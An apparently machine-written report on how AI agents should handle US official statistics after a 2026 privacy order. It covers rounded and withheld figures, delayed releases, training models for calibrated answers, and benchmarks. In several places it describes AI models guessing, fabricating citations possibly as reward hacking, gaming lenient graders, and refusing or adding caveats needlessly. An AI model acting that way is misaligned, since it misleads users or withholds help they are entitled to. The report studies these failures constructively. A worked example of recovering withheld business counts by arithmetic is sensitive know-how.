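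An agent can't assume that a figure is free of noise just because the Bureau released it after June 2026. The Bureau can keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026), a report on a public session with the Bureau's leaders, states that the annual population estimates, which start from the 2020 census, continue on this basis. Research papers by Bureau staff can also use noise if they carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own.

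This timetable combines the Bureau's post with details from Hart:

| Product | What changes | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 census | The Bureau has to choose new methods. | Trial data in mid-to-late 2027, decisions in 2028 |
| American Community Survey | New methods gradually replace the old ones. | Complete by 2029 |
| Other surveys of people and households | The Bureau will assess the risks and look for new methods. | No date |
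| Most economic indicators | Nothing, because they already rely on suppression. | |
| Quarterly Financial Report | It returns to suppression. | No date |
| County Business Patterns (jobs and businesses by county and industry) | The Bureau is looking for an alternative to noise. | No date |
| Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (job statistics based on state records) | Noise continues for now, because about a dozen states require it. | When the state agreements change |

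BEA moved faster and had already stopped using noise in a June 10 release on foreign investment, according to *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), a fact sheet from APDU, an association of data users.

### Will the new figures be more accurate?

The Department's main argument is accuracy. The Bureau wrote in its post that noise had raised concerns about less accurate and less trustworthy statistics. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, told the August session that the Bureau would now "disseminate more or less what it's collected".

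Supporters also argue that people can see rounding and gaps in a table but can't see noise. Kiryas Joel, a New York village founded by Hasidic Jews, has 17 Native American residents in the 2020 census tables. Simon Kissane, a reader commenting on a post by critics of the order, doubts the figure but can't tell whether it comes from noise, a mistake on a form or 17 real people. A published "fewer than 20" would be less precise, but readers would know what it meant.

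Kissane was answering *An American privacy emergency*, a post by the computer scientist Dwork with six co-signers, including John Abowd, the first author of the paper on the 2020 algorithm. They argue that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker privacy or both. They point out that agencies adopted noise because grouping and withholding couldn't protect detailed local figures.

Small places could lose the most information. APDU notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents, so even county figures could be hard to publish there. A school district that needs the number of children of each age might get counts only for five- or ten-year age groups. North Carolina's state budget office, NC OSBM (2026), also warns that local data may become less timely, useful and detailed.

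Rounding to the nearest 10 changes a count by 2.5 on average, which is more than the average error of 1.75 that the 2020 privacy system added to a county's population, but less than the error of about five it added to a block's. The exact rounding rules therefore matter, and the Bureau hasn't announced them for most products. If rounding to 10 doesn't protect blocks well enough, the Bureau may have to round more coarsely or stop publishing some block figures.

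CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of the 2025 one-year ACS tables with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive sign that data had disappeared. This first evidence is reassuring but weak, because the main one-year tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people, where privacy is easiest to protect, and the survey won't fully comply with the order until 2029.

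The two sides also disagree about how the Department made the decision. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the order overrides the agencies' technical expertise and took effect without public comment. At the August session, the Bureau's Michael Hawes called the balance between accuracy and privacy a policy decision, but he also said of the order, "There will be consequences." Hart adds that choosing a privacy-loss budget was always a policy decision, though the Bureau presented it as technical. This is a fair point about who should decide, but it doesn't show that the Department decided well.

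Dwork and colleagues go further and say the motive is political. They cite a complaint by the Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, that differential privacy makes it impossible to find out individuals' citizenship status. The complaint is evidence of what an outside group wanted. The order itself doesn't mention citizenship and says it doesn't override any law. According to Hart, the Bureau still treats re-identifying a person as unacceptable.

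Hart's organization, the Data Foundation, takes no position on whether the order should stand. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that many experts think the alternative to noisy data is often less data, not perfectly accurate data. If a user asks an agent why the Bureau stopped adding noise, the agent should give the Department's stated reason and mention that many statisticians and data users dispute it.

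### Rounded figures

A count rounded to the nearest 10 can be off by up to 5 in either direction. If a table shows 340 renters, the count before rounding was between 335 and 344 (or 345, depending on how the agency rounds a final 5). In most answers, "about 340" is enough.

This range is certain to contain the count before rounding, unlike a 90% margin of error. But it accounts only for rounding. If the 340 is a survey estimate, its margin of error may be much larger.

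Calculations with rounded figures need more care. Suppose a table rounded to the nearest 10 shows 340 renters in a town one year and 350 the next. The number certainly rose, but the increase could be anything from 1 to 19. If the table shows 340 in both years, an agent shouldn't say nothing changed, because the number could have gone up or down by as much as 9.

Rounding can make percentages of small groups very inaccurate. If a table shows that 10 of a village's 40 renters are over 65, and both counts are rounded to the nearest 10, the share looks like 25% but could be anywhere from 11% (5 of 44) to 40% (14 of 35). If the statistical agency publishes its own percentage, the agent should use that.

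When an agent adds up rounded counts, the errors partly cancel. The sum of ten counts, each rounded to the nearest 10, could be off by 50 in the worst case, but it will usually be within about 15. As with noisy counts, the agency's own total is better than the sum.

An agent also has to check how the agency rounds. The Bureau can still use random rounding like Statistics Canada's, though not for the 2030 census and only with approval for each product. Under such a rule, 340 could stand for anything from 331 to 349, so the range is nearly twice as wide. (It is a little odd that the order allows this, since it also changes figures at random.)

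An agent should not state a figure more precisely than it was published. If a table gives a factory's workforce as "20 to 49", the agent should repeat that range, not report the midpoint of about 35. Likewise, if a table rounded to the nearest 10 shows "0", the agent should say "fewer than five", not "none".

### Withheld figures

A withheld figure often appears as a blank or a symbol, and software can easily turn it into a zero. Suppose a county has 120 workers in one industry, 80 in a second and a withheld number in a third. An agent that reports a total of 200 is probably wrong, but it could correctly say "at least 200". If it ranks the industries by size, it should leave out the third and say so.

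The agent should also give the right reason for a missing figure. The Census Bureau's *Suppression of 2024 ACS 1-Year ACS Comparison Profiles* explains that congressional districts in five states have no 2024 tables comparing them with earlier years because their boundaries had changed and the comparison would have been misleading. Other tables were withheld because the sample was too small. An agent that sees the word "suppression" might wrongly assume that the Bureau was protecting privacy. If the documentation gives no reason, the agent should say that it doesn't know why the figure is missing.

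When an agency withholds a figure, the agent can explain why and offer a broader one. Suppose someone who wants to open a brewery asks how many people work in breweries in a small county. The agent could answer, "The Census Bureau withholds that figure to protect individual businesses. I can give you the county's total for all beverage makers, or the state's total for breweries." Offering both makes sense because the better choice depends on what the person wants to know.

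An agent shouldn't multiply the number of breweries in a county by the state's average staff per brewery and present the result as the county's figure. If the county has only one brewery, the result is a guess about a particular company. The state average may still help the person plan, as long as the agent describes it as a state average.

Researchers can sometimes apply to use the confidential records in a secure government facility. APDU describes this process as slow and costly, so it is worth mentioning to an academic but is little help to someone planning to open a brewery.

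### Late releases

The one-year ACS estimates for 2024 came out on September 11, 2025. On August 4, 2026, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no release date for the 2025 estimates because it was still working out how to comply with the order. It published them on October 29, about seven weeks later than the year before.

An agent asked for Arizona's 2025 poverty rate from the ACS could have given this answer in September, but by November it was wrong: "The Census Bureau hasn't published it yet, because it is adapting the survey's tables to a new privacy order. The newest one-year figure is for 2024."

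An agent that relied on old pages could still say today that the release is delayed indefinitely. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce in September about an "indefinite delay", and APDU's fact sheet from August uses similar words. Both descriptions were reasonable at the time, although the Bureau had said it hoped to publish later in the year. The safest source for a release date is the agency's own schedule, checked on the day of the question.

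When one product is delayed, another source may also have published a figure. The national poverty rate for 2025 comes from a different survey than the ACS, and the Bureau scheduled its release for September 15 in the same announcement that gave no date for the ACS.

The five-year estimates are now late as well. They normally come out every December (Kuhnen, 2026, *Data shines a light on community needs*), but on December 4, 2026, the Bureau said it was working towards a release in January 2027. *Census Bureau Targets January 2027 for 2021-2025 ACS 5-Year Estimates* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives no exact day or reason. The privacy order is a plausible cause, but an agent shouldn't state it as fact. If asked for a small town's poverty rate, the agent could say, "The newest figure is for 2020–2024. The Census Bureau plans to release the 2021–2025 estimates in January."

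It shouldn't extend the trend from earlier years to fill the gap, unless the user asks for a projection.

### Four staff counts from five totals

Sometimes an agent could work out a withheld figure exactly. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Each has one brewery and one bottling company, so the agency publishes only combined totals. With invented numbers, the staff counts might be:

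| | Brewery | Bottling company | Published total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Bend | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| South Bend | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Published total | 65 | 25 | |

The agency withholds the four numbers in the middle, but it publishes the number of people who work for publicly owned companies, which is 55. Two of the four businesses, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company, are publicly owned.

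Anyone can now find all four numbers:

1. Add the brewing total and the publicly owned total: 65 + 55 = 120. This counts the North Bend brewery twice and both South Bend businesses once.
2. Subtract the South Bend total: 120 − 40 = 80. This is twice the staff of the North Bend brewery, which therefore has 40.
3. Subtract 40 from the other totals that include this brewery. The South Bend brewery has 65 − 40 = 25, the North Bend bottling company has 50 − 40 = 10, and the South Bend bottling company has 55 − 40 = 15.

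Each total looks harmless alone. Without the ownership figure, the North Bend brewery could have anywhere from 25 to 50 workers.

Dwork and colleagues conclude that, without noise, simple arithmetic destroys confidentiality. Their example shows this only for grouping, but the order also allows rounding and withholding. If the agency rounded all five totals to the nearest 10 (with halves rounded up), they would be 50, 40, 70, 30 and 60. The North Bend brewery could then have anywhere from 38 to 46 workers. A competitor wouldn't know the exact number but might find that range close enough. Withholding the ownership figure would protect the businesses better, but it would cause the loss of detail that critics expect.

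The Bureau would presumably notice a case this simple. Checking thousands of overlapping tables is much harder, and Hart lists how to do it under the new rules among the questions the Bureau still has to answer.

### Should an agent do this on request?

An agent that can run code could solve puzzles like this for a whole state. Suppose a user gives it five real published totals and asks how many people each business employs.

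Confidentiality law doesn't settle whether an agent should work out a withheld figure from published ones. Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Commerce Department's officers and employees to publish census data that identify a person or business, and a separate law protects the data that BEA collects. People given access to the confidential records must also swear to protect them. These duties don't extend to an ordinary user who subtracts one published number from another, or to the company that built the agent, although a contract or another law might apply. An agent that refuses to do the calculation therefore shouldn't tell the user that it's illegal.

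There are good arguments for helping. The totals are public and the method is school algebra, so a refusal won't stop a determined person. Researchers and agencies need to run such attacks to find weak tables before someone else does. Subtraction is also an ordinary part of statistics, and an agent that treated every subtraction as an attack couldn't do much of its work. The harm to individuals may be small so far. CTData's *Differential Privacy* says that identifying people from published data is possible in theory but hasn't happened yet.

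The main argument for refusing to work out withheld figures is that people and businesses answered on the promise that their answers would stay confidential. Disclosure harms a business just as much if it comes from an outsider as from the Bureau, and businesses that stop trusting the Bureau may stop answering. Each calculation is easy, but few people would spend a weekend combining tables to learn how many workers a rival has. Many might type a one-line question, so an agent that always helps could make a rare kind of disclosure common.

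The answer could also be wrong. The Bureau has historically added noise to County Business Patterns, the real counterpart of the brewery example, so an agent that solved those equations would get staff counts that look exact but that the companies never reported.

On balance, an agent should refuse to work out a real withheld figure that describes one identifiable person, household or business. It can still explain the method, solve examples with invented numbers, and help an agency test its own tables before publication. It can also subtract a city's population from its county's, because the result describes thousands of people. If a company states its staff numbers on its website, the agent can quote them.

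The hard cases are in between, such as a researcher who wants to test whether withheld figures can be recovered from tables that are already public. The agent could help write code that counts the recoverable figures without listing them, and suggest reporting the problem to the agency. This protects the figures less than refusing would, since the researcher could change the code to print them, but it allows useful work.

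When an agent does refuse, it should give the real reason. In the brewery example, it could say, "The agency withheld this number to protect a single business, so I won't try to work it out from the other totals. I can give you the figure for the whole county." It shouldn't say that the number can't be calculated, because that would be false.

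## How can calibrated answers about statistics be trained?

Developers can train a model to give calibrated answers by changing what they reward. Ordinary training often gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, so guessing can only raise the model's score. In experiments with small models, penalties for wrong answers and for misplaced confidence made a large difference. But those experiments used puzzles, math problems and general knowledge, and confidence training worked much less well on topics the models hadn't been trained on.

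### Why does ordinary training reward guessing?

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers make it more useful, often through reinforcement learning, in which people or software score the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

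*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that both stages of training encourage guessing. The paper proves that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. Such misjudgments are unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern and rarely appear in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the text.

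A small town's poverty rate is probably more like a person's birthday than a country's capital, which a language model sees often in training. The model may know that college towns have high poverty rates and use that to get near the right figure, but it can't infer the exact digits from a pattern.

Post-training could correct this, but the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one answers "I don't know" while the other guesses and gets four right. The model that guesses scores 64 to the other's 60, although it has made 36 false statements. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose between models and methods, so models continue to guess.

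In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the same team had models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a company that looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when the scoring subtracted one point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

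### Is scoring the whole cause?

Accuracy-only scoring is only part of the cause. Kalai and colleagues' argument starts with pretraining, and human preferences are another likely cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones. A model trained on their ratings can learn to sound sure, and a better benchmark wouldn't change the raters' preferences.

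*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucinations on every input, but a system that can decline to answer can avoid them. Kalai and colleagues describe one that has a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't be very useful.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that incentives alone can't produce perfectly precise abstention, because a language model has no built-in way to detect missing information. In its experiments, an external checker screened the answers and let no false ones through. This is a good argument for checking figures against a database but a weak one against better incentives, because imperfect abstention can still be useful.

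Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the effect of post-training more directly, with 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Across twelve versions of openly available models, the rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations made fabrication much more common in the post-trained models, but not in the pretrained ones.

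Naboulsi concludes that rewards possibly caused models to produce more citations on request, but that this is not proven. A model that had only become better at following instructions would also produce more of them. Researchers would need to change the reward and see whether the behavior changes. Several teams have run experiments of this kind, but not for citations.

### Penalizing wrong answers

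*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses the scoring from the answer-or-abstain rule as a training reward. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer receives a set penalty.

They first tested whether telling a model about the penalty was enough. They told eleven leading models about penalties of up to 100 points, and the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Kalai and colleagues had slightly better results with four leading models, which abstained more as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

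Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth. They repeated the training with different penalties:

| Penalty | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | About 15% | Almost none |
| 1, 2 or 5 | Under 2% | 5–10% of easy puzzles, 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | Under 1% | About 10% of easy puzzles, over 95% of hard ones |
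| 20 | None | Every puzzle |

With a penalty of 20, the model learned never to answer. This is probably because a model makes many mistakes before it learns to solve the puzzles, so abstaining looks like the best choice early in training. The model with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles at one point, but it recovered.

The team repeated the experiment with a larger model and harder math problems. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but right answers also fell, from 88.6% to about 63%. The model lost about three right answers for every wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. A penalty of 1 was better for most purposes because wrong answers fell to 6.25% while right answers fell by only one percentage point.

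A single model can't easily suit users who need different levels of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training one model to adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

They also used abstentions to decide when to try another model. When a cautious model declined a math problem, they passed it to one with a lower penalty for wrong answers, and so on down to the model with no penalty. This got 90% of the problems right with an average of 1.58 attempts. An agent that answers questions about official statistics has a better option than trying another model, because it can query the agency's database when it can't recall a figure.

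*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tests a more generous reward, which gives full credit for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. A model could earn full credit by never answering, so the method also penalizes it for behaving too differently from the original model. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of general knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so most of its answers were still wrong.

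### Rewarding honest confidence

If a model states its confidence, each user can decide whether that is good enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to give an answer and a confidence level with this reward:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward |
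| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 90% | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 |
| Right | 30% | 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 |
| Wrong | 30% | 0 − 0.3² = −0.09 |
| Wrong | 90% | 0 − 0.9² = −0.81 |

Honesty is the best strategy under this rule. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The second part is zero only when q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.27. The first part grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

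The reward must score both the correctness of the answer and the accuracy of the stated confidence. If it scored only the confidence, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

The choice of penalty also matters. Forecasters often use a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as a wrong forecast becomes more confident. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. With a logarithmic penalty, giving that answer with 50% confidence scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, but giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. The model would learn to answer hard questions wrongly on purpose. The squared penalty prevents this because it can never exceed 1.

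Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. An agent is in a similar position when a database returns only part of the data it needs.

| Training | Right answers | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
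| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so 0.03 means a gap of three percentage points. The confidence reward nearly eliminated this gap on familiar questions and barely reduced accuracy. The ordinary reward made calibration worse on the other datasets, which supports the argument that accuracy-only rewards contribute to poor calibration.

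Asking a model to think about its uncertainty helped much less. It lowered the calibration error of the model trained with the ordinary reward only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even without such reasoning.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared a version of this method with their own on math problems. The two did equally well when errors weren't penalized, but their own method scored higher when errors were penalized. A stated confidence is still useful for official statistics, because an agent usually doesn't know how much an error would harm the user.

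### Rewarding a useful refusal

"I don't know" is not much help to someone who wants Flagstaff's supplemental poverty rate, because it doesn't explain that the figure isn't available for towns. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, reward a model for explaining what is missing:

| Question | Response | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanswerable | Declines and correctly explains why | 1 |
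| Unanswerable | Declines with a wrong explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Gives an answer | 0 |
| Answerable | Gives the right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Gives a wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | Declines | −1 |

Another small model checks the explanation against a reference. The explanation can also take the form of a follow-up question that asks the user for the missing detail. (The model earns a further point for using the right format.)

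After this training, a model with 3 billion parameters declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%. It both declined and gave a correct explanation for 55.1%, up from 0.6%. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 did both for 46.5%.

With this training, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, so Liang and colleagues say that it didn't reduce performance on them. But a version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, so learning to abstain probably lowered accuracy by about ten points. Prompting alone can provide some of the benefit. With five worked examples in its prompt, the original model declined 44.4% of unanswerable questions and correctly explained why.

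The reward has a serious flaw for official statistics. On an answerable question, it subtracts a point for declining but nothing for a wrong answer, so a model that can't recall a published figure scores best by always guessing. This scoring may be reasonable for a math problem that the model could solve with more effort. For an agent, it makes sense to penalize declining only when a query would have found the figure, and a wrong figure should still lose more points.

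Some penalty for needless refusals does seem necessary. When Liang and colleagues removed it, the model declined 36.2% of answerable questions instead of 20.4%.

They also left out ambiguous questions, like the one about the poverty rate in "Flagstaff". An agent has to learn to handle these from other examples, like the ones Xie and colleagues used for Shopify's business-data assistant.

### Do models know more than they write?

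Training changes what a model writes, but researchers can also read its internal calculations. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) at the Bank of England gave small open models unfinished sentences about the population, income or unemployment rate of a particular place. For each place, they saved 4,096 numbers from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it produces as it processes text, and used a simple regression to estimate the statistic from them. They trained the regression on some places and tested it on others, and for US counties the test places were always in different states from the training places.

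The regression on the hidden states usually ranked places more accurately than the model's written answers did. Its advantage was largest for less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. For population and unemployment, the written answers were as good or better. Trained on only 25 places with known values, the regression already beat the written answers for most statistics.

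So a model's hidden states can contain information that its text leaves out. Buckmann and colleagues measured how well the estimates ranked places, not whether the model could distinguish right figures from wrong ones. Their results therefore don't show that hidden states also contain a better confidence signal that software could use to decide when to query a database.

Damani and colleagues trained a simple model to read confidence from a language model's hidden states. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it gave the right one higher confidence only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The confidence levels that their trained language model wrote down were higher for the right answer 69% of the time. A better way of reading hidden states might improve on the 55%, but it would work only for models whose developers give access to those states.

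An agent that used a hidden-state estimate would also have to label it as an estimate, because it is not a published figure. Buckmann and colleagues used state figures to estimate county figures, which could be useful where an agency publishes nothing for counties. This worked for most of the statistics they tried, but for population it did worse than random guessing.

### Training tasks from official data

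Official data could supply training tasks for all these rewards. Combining them is a proposal, though parts of it have precedents. DataGemma learned to write database questions from about 400 examples. Xie and colleagues trained their assistant on 13,853 requests, including 1,086 that it should hand back.

An agency's API can supply huge numbers of questions whose answers software can grade. Each question needs a date, because agencies revise their figures. Developers could give the agent a copy of the database as it stood on a chosen day and grade its answers against that copy.

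Published margins of error could serve as training targets for the ranges an agent gives. For example, an agent that looks up the Tohono O'odham population should give a 90% range of 8,083 to 9,867. If the agent adds two estimates, software can check the margin of error it gives for the sum.

These targets cover only sampling error, so an agent can't learn from them how close a figure is to the true value. The confidence reward has the same limitation, because software can grade an answer only against the published figure.

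The agent also needs labels for what to do, and software could derive many of these from an agency's list of tables and places:

| Question | What the agency publishes | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the poverty rate in the city of Flagstaff? | The exact figure | Query |
| How many poor people live in these two towns together? | A figure for each town | Calculate, and label the result |
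| What is the poverty rate in my county? | A figure for every county | Ask which county |
| What is Flagstaff's supplemental poverty rate? | Nothing for towns | Abstain, and offer the official rate |

Less obvious cases need judgment. Xie and colleagues had AI models from three companies label past requests and kept a label only if all of them agreed. When a panel of four such models assigned a label, it matched the human label about 96% of the time, compared with about 90% for the best single model.

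The size of each reward would need testing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining loses 0.5 to discourage needless refusals. The agent should then answer from memory whenever it is more than 62.5% sure. Without the penalty for declining, the threshold would be 75%. The lower threshold would teach the agent to guess too readily when the database is down, so declining should carry no penalty if the agent has no way to look the figure up.

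### How could the training go wrong?

If the grader gave credit for any mention of uncertainty, an agent could learn to attach the same caveat to every answer. Naboulsi found a similar weakness in a scoring model that used only surface features of citations. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time because they contained more citations, whether or not the sources existed. The training tasks should therefore include many questions that need no caveat, such as Arizona's population in the 2020 census, and the grader should deduct points for unnecessary caveats.

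An agent that answers from memory could also learn to give very wide ranges. A poverty rate "between 0% and 100%" is always right and never useful. Forecasters have a standard solution, the interval score, which charges for width as well as for misses. For a 90% range, the cost is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the figure falls outside it. If the published rate is 18.2%, the costs are:

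| Range | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| 17% to 19% | 2 |
| 15% to 25% | 10 |
| 19% to 21% | 2 + 20 × 0.8 = 18 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 |

A fairly wide range that contains the figure beats a narrow one that misses it, but an absurdly wide one is worst of all.

A model that practices repeatedly with the same figures may memorize them along with a high confidence. An agent trained in June 2026 could learn that the supplemental poverty rate for 2024 was 12.9% and that it can be 99% sure. Its calibration would look excellent until the Census Bureau corrected the figure. To teach the agent to check, developers could change the numbers in the practice database so that only a query gives the right answer. But the model might then learn false figures about real places. Developers could avoid that by using invented towns, though the agent would get less practice at finding real ones.

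Staying calibrated on new topics may be the hardest problem. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, calibration error rose from 0.03 on familiar questions to 0.21 on the other datasets. An error of 0.21 could mean stating 80% confidence and being right 59% of the time. Their model for math problems had an error of 0.10 on math and 0.25 on other topics. A short round of extra training on written examples reduced the 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those other topics fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

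Mohamadi and colleagues' result is more encouraging, because their penalty training on one set of medical questions also worked on another. But those two sets are much more alike than, say, US poverty rates and Canadian crop yields. The main reward experiments also trained only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the leading models of late 2026 may be better at applying what they learn to unfamiliar data. Developers could test this by training an agent on several agencies' data and then asking it about an agency left out of the training. If its stated confidence still matches its accuracy, it has probably learned more than the tables it trained on.

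## How can honesty about official statistics be tested?

A good test would check whether an agent takes the right action, gives the right figure and states the right amount of uncertainty. No existing test seems to do all of this for official statistics, but several cover parts of it. Their flaws also show how to build a better one.

### What do existing tests measure?

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 22,066 questions and answers about UK government services, based on 2,781 pages of the government's website. They tested 11 models on topics such as benefits, taxes and childcare. Their software checks whether a model abstained. If the model answered, the software splits the response into separate claims and compares them with the reference answer.

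Typical scores were high, but some answers were badly wrong. The Open Data Institute, the British organization that led the project, reported that one model told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland, where it isn't.

The models abstained on at most 1.6% of the questions, which Majithia and colleagues take as a sign that models rarely admit ignorance. But every question came from a page that answers it, so the test can't show whether a model abstains when no answer exists. The software also leaves abstentions out of the accuracy score, so a model could raise its average by declining to answer the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

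The grading also looks too generous. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average score, 0.87 out of 1, although its answers contained on average about 17 more claims than the reference answers. The average reference answer has about 500 characters, too few to support most of those extra claims, so a strict grader would have given a much lower score.

A 2024 software package called folktexts tests a model's confidence. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner described people from real American Community Survey records to a model and asked how likely each person was to earn more than $50,000.

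Measured calibration depended heavily on the question format. When GPT-4o mini had to choose between two answers, the probabilities it assigned to them were off by 24 percentage points on average, compared with only 5 points when it had to state a probability as a number. A calibration test should therefore ask for confidence in the same form that the finished product will show.

Calibration alone isn't enough, either. If 37% of people earn more than $50,000, a model that gives everyone a 37% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help users tell who earns more. The test also measures uncertainty about individuals, while the uncertainty that matters most here is about published figures. A model should express uncertainty about one nurse's income, but almost none about a median income it has just read in an ACS table.

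In *Question Answering over Tabular Data with DataBench*, Osés Grijalba, Ureña-López and colleagues (2024) presented an early test of answering questions about tables, with 1,300 questions about 65 datasets on subjects from taxi rides to diabetes. ChatGPT 3.5 got 63% right when it wrote code and about 33% when it read the table as text. Current models are far better, so these scores are of little use for judging them.

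When ChatGPT read a DataBench table as text and named the wrong columns as the ones it had used, its answer was still right 32% of the time, probably in part through lucky guesses, since a fifth of the questions have only two possible answers. When it named the right columns, its answer was right 38% of the time. A test should therefore check the source as well as the number. DataBench has no questions that call for abstention or a margin of error.

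*Measuring Large Language Model Understanding of Federal Statistical Data* (2025), a project of America's DataHub, is the closest to a test on official statistics. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, is building the test and has subject experts review the questions and reference answers. NORC found that AI systems often miss footnotes, release notes and revisions unless the prompt mentions them. It also recommends including ambiguous and unusual questions, because an average score can hide how a model handles them. Its list of lessons gives no scores, so it helps with test design but doesn't show how well models perform.

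### When the grader is wrong

A test can make a model look much worse than it is. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write code to answer 30 requests using Eurostat's database, with three independent runs per request. An answer counted as correct only if the dataset, filters, format, values and unit were all right.

With a description of the dataset and up to three attempts, Claude first scored 53.3%. Many of its rankings were correct but labeled each country's code "geo" instead of "code", which the grading program required but the prompt hadn't mentioned. When Necula stated the required format and reran the test, the score rose to 76.7%. Even then, about one in five answers was wrong when the code ran without an error message to warn the user.

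The same problem affects a larger test from the Netherlands. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,559 questions in English and Dutch about tables from Statistics Netherlands, which models answer by writing a database query. Even with the right tables supplied, GPT-6 Sol's results fully matched the expected ones on only about 10% of the questions. But depending on the model and language, 17% to 53% of the questions failed this check even though the query selected and returned exactly the right data and values. These results typically differed from the expected ones only in their columns.

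A grader can also be too lenient. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested models on statistics for US counties and accepted any number within 2% of the right one. That tolerance is reasonable for a population recalled from memory. But an agent that has read a table giving a poverty rate of 18.2% should never answer 18.5%, which would still be marked correct. A better grader would accept "18.2%" and the rounded "18%" but reject "18.5%".

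### A proposed set of questions

The following design is a proposal, and nobody has tested it yet. It has eight types of question:

| Type | Example | Right action | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain lookup | What is the 2020–2024 poverty rate in the city of Flagstaff? | Look it up and name the source | A wrong figure, a refusal or a needless warning |
| Revised figure | What was the US supplemental poverty rate in 2024? | Give the corrected 13.0% | Giving the original 12.9% as current |
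| Ambiguous place or concept | What is the poverty rate in Flagstaff? | Name the place and measure used, or ask | One figure without saying what it covers |
| Derived figure | How many poor people live in these two towns together? | Calculate it, label it and give a margin of error | Presenting the sum as a published figure |
| Difference within the margin of error | Which of these two areas has more poor people? | Say which estimate is higher and that the difference may be due to chance | Naming one area as if the data settled it |
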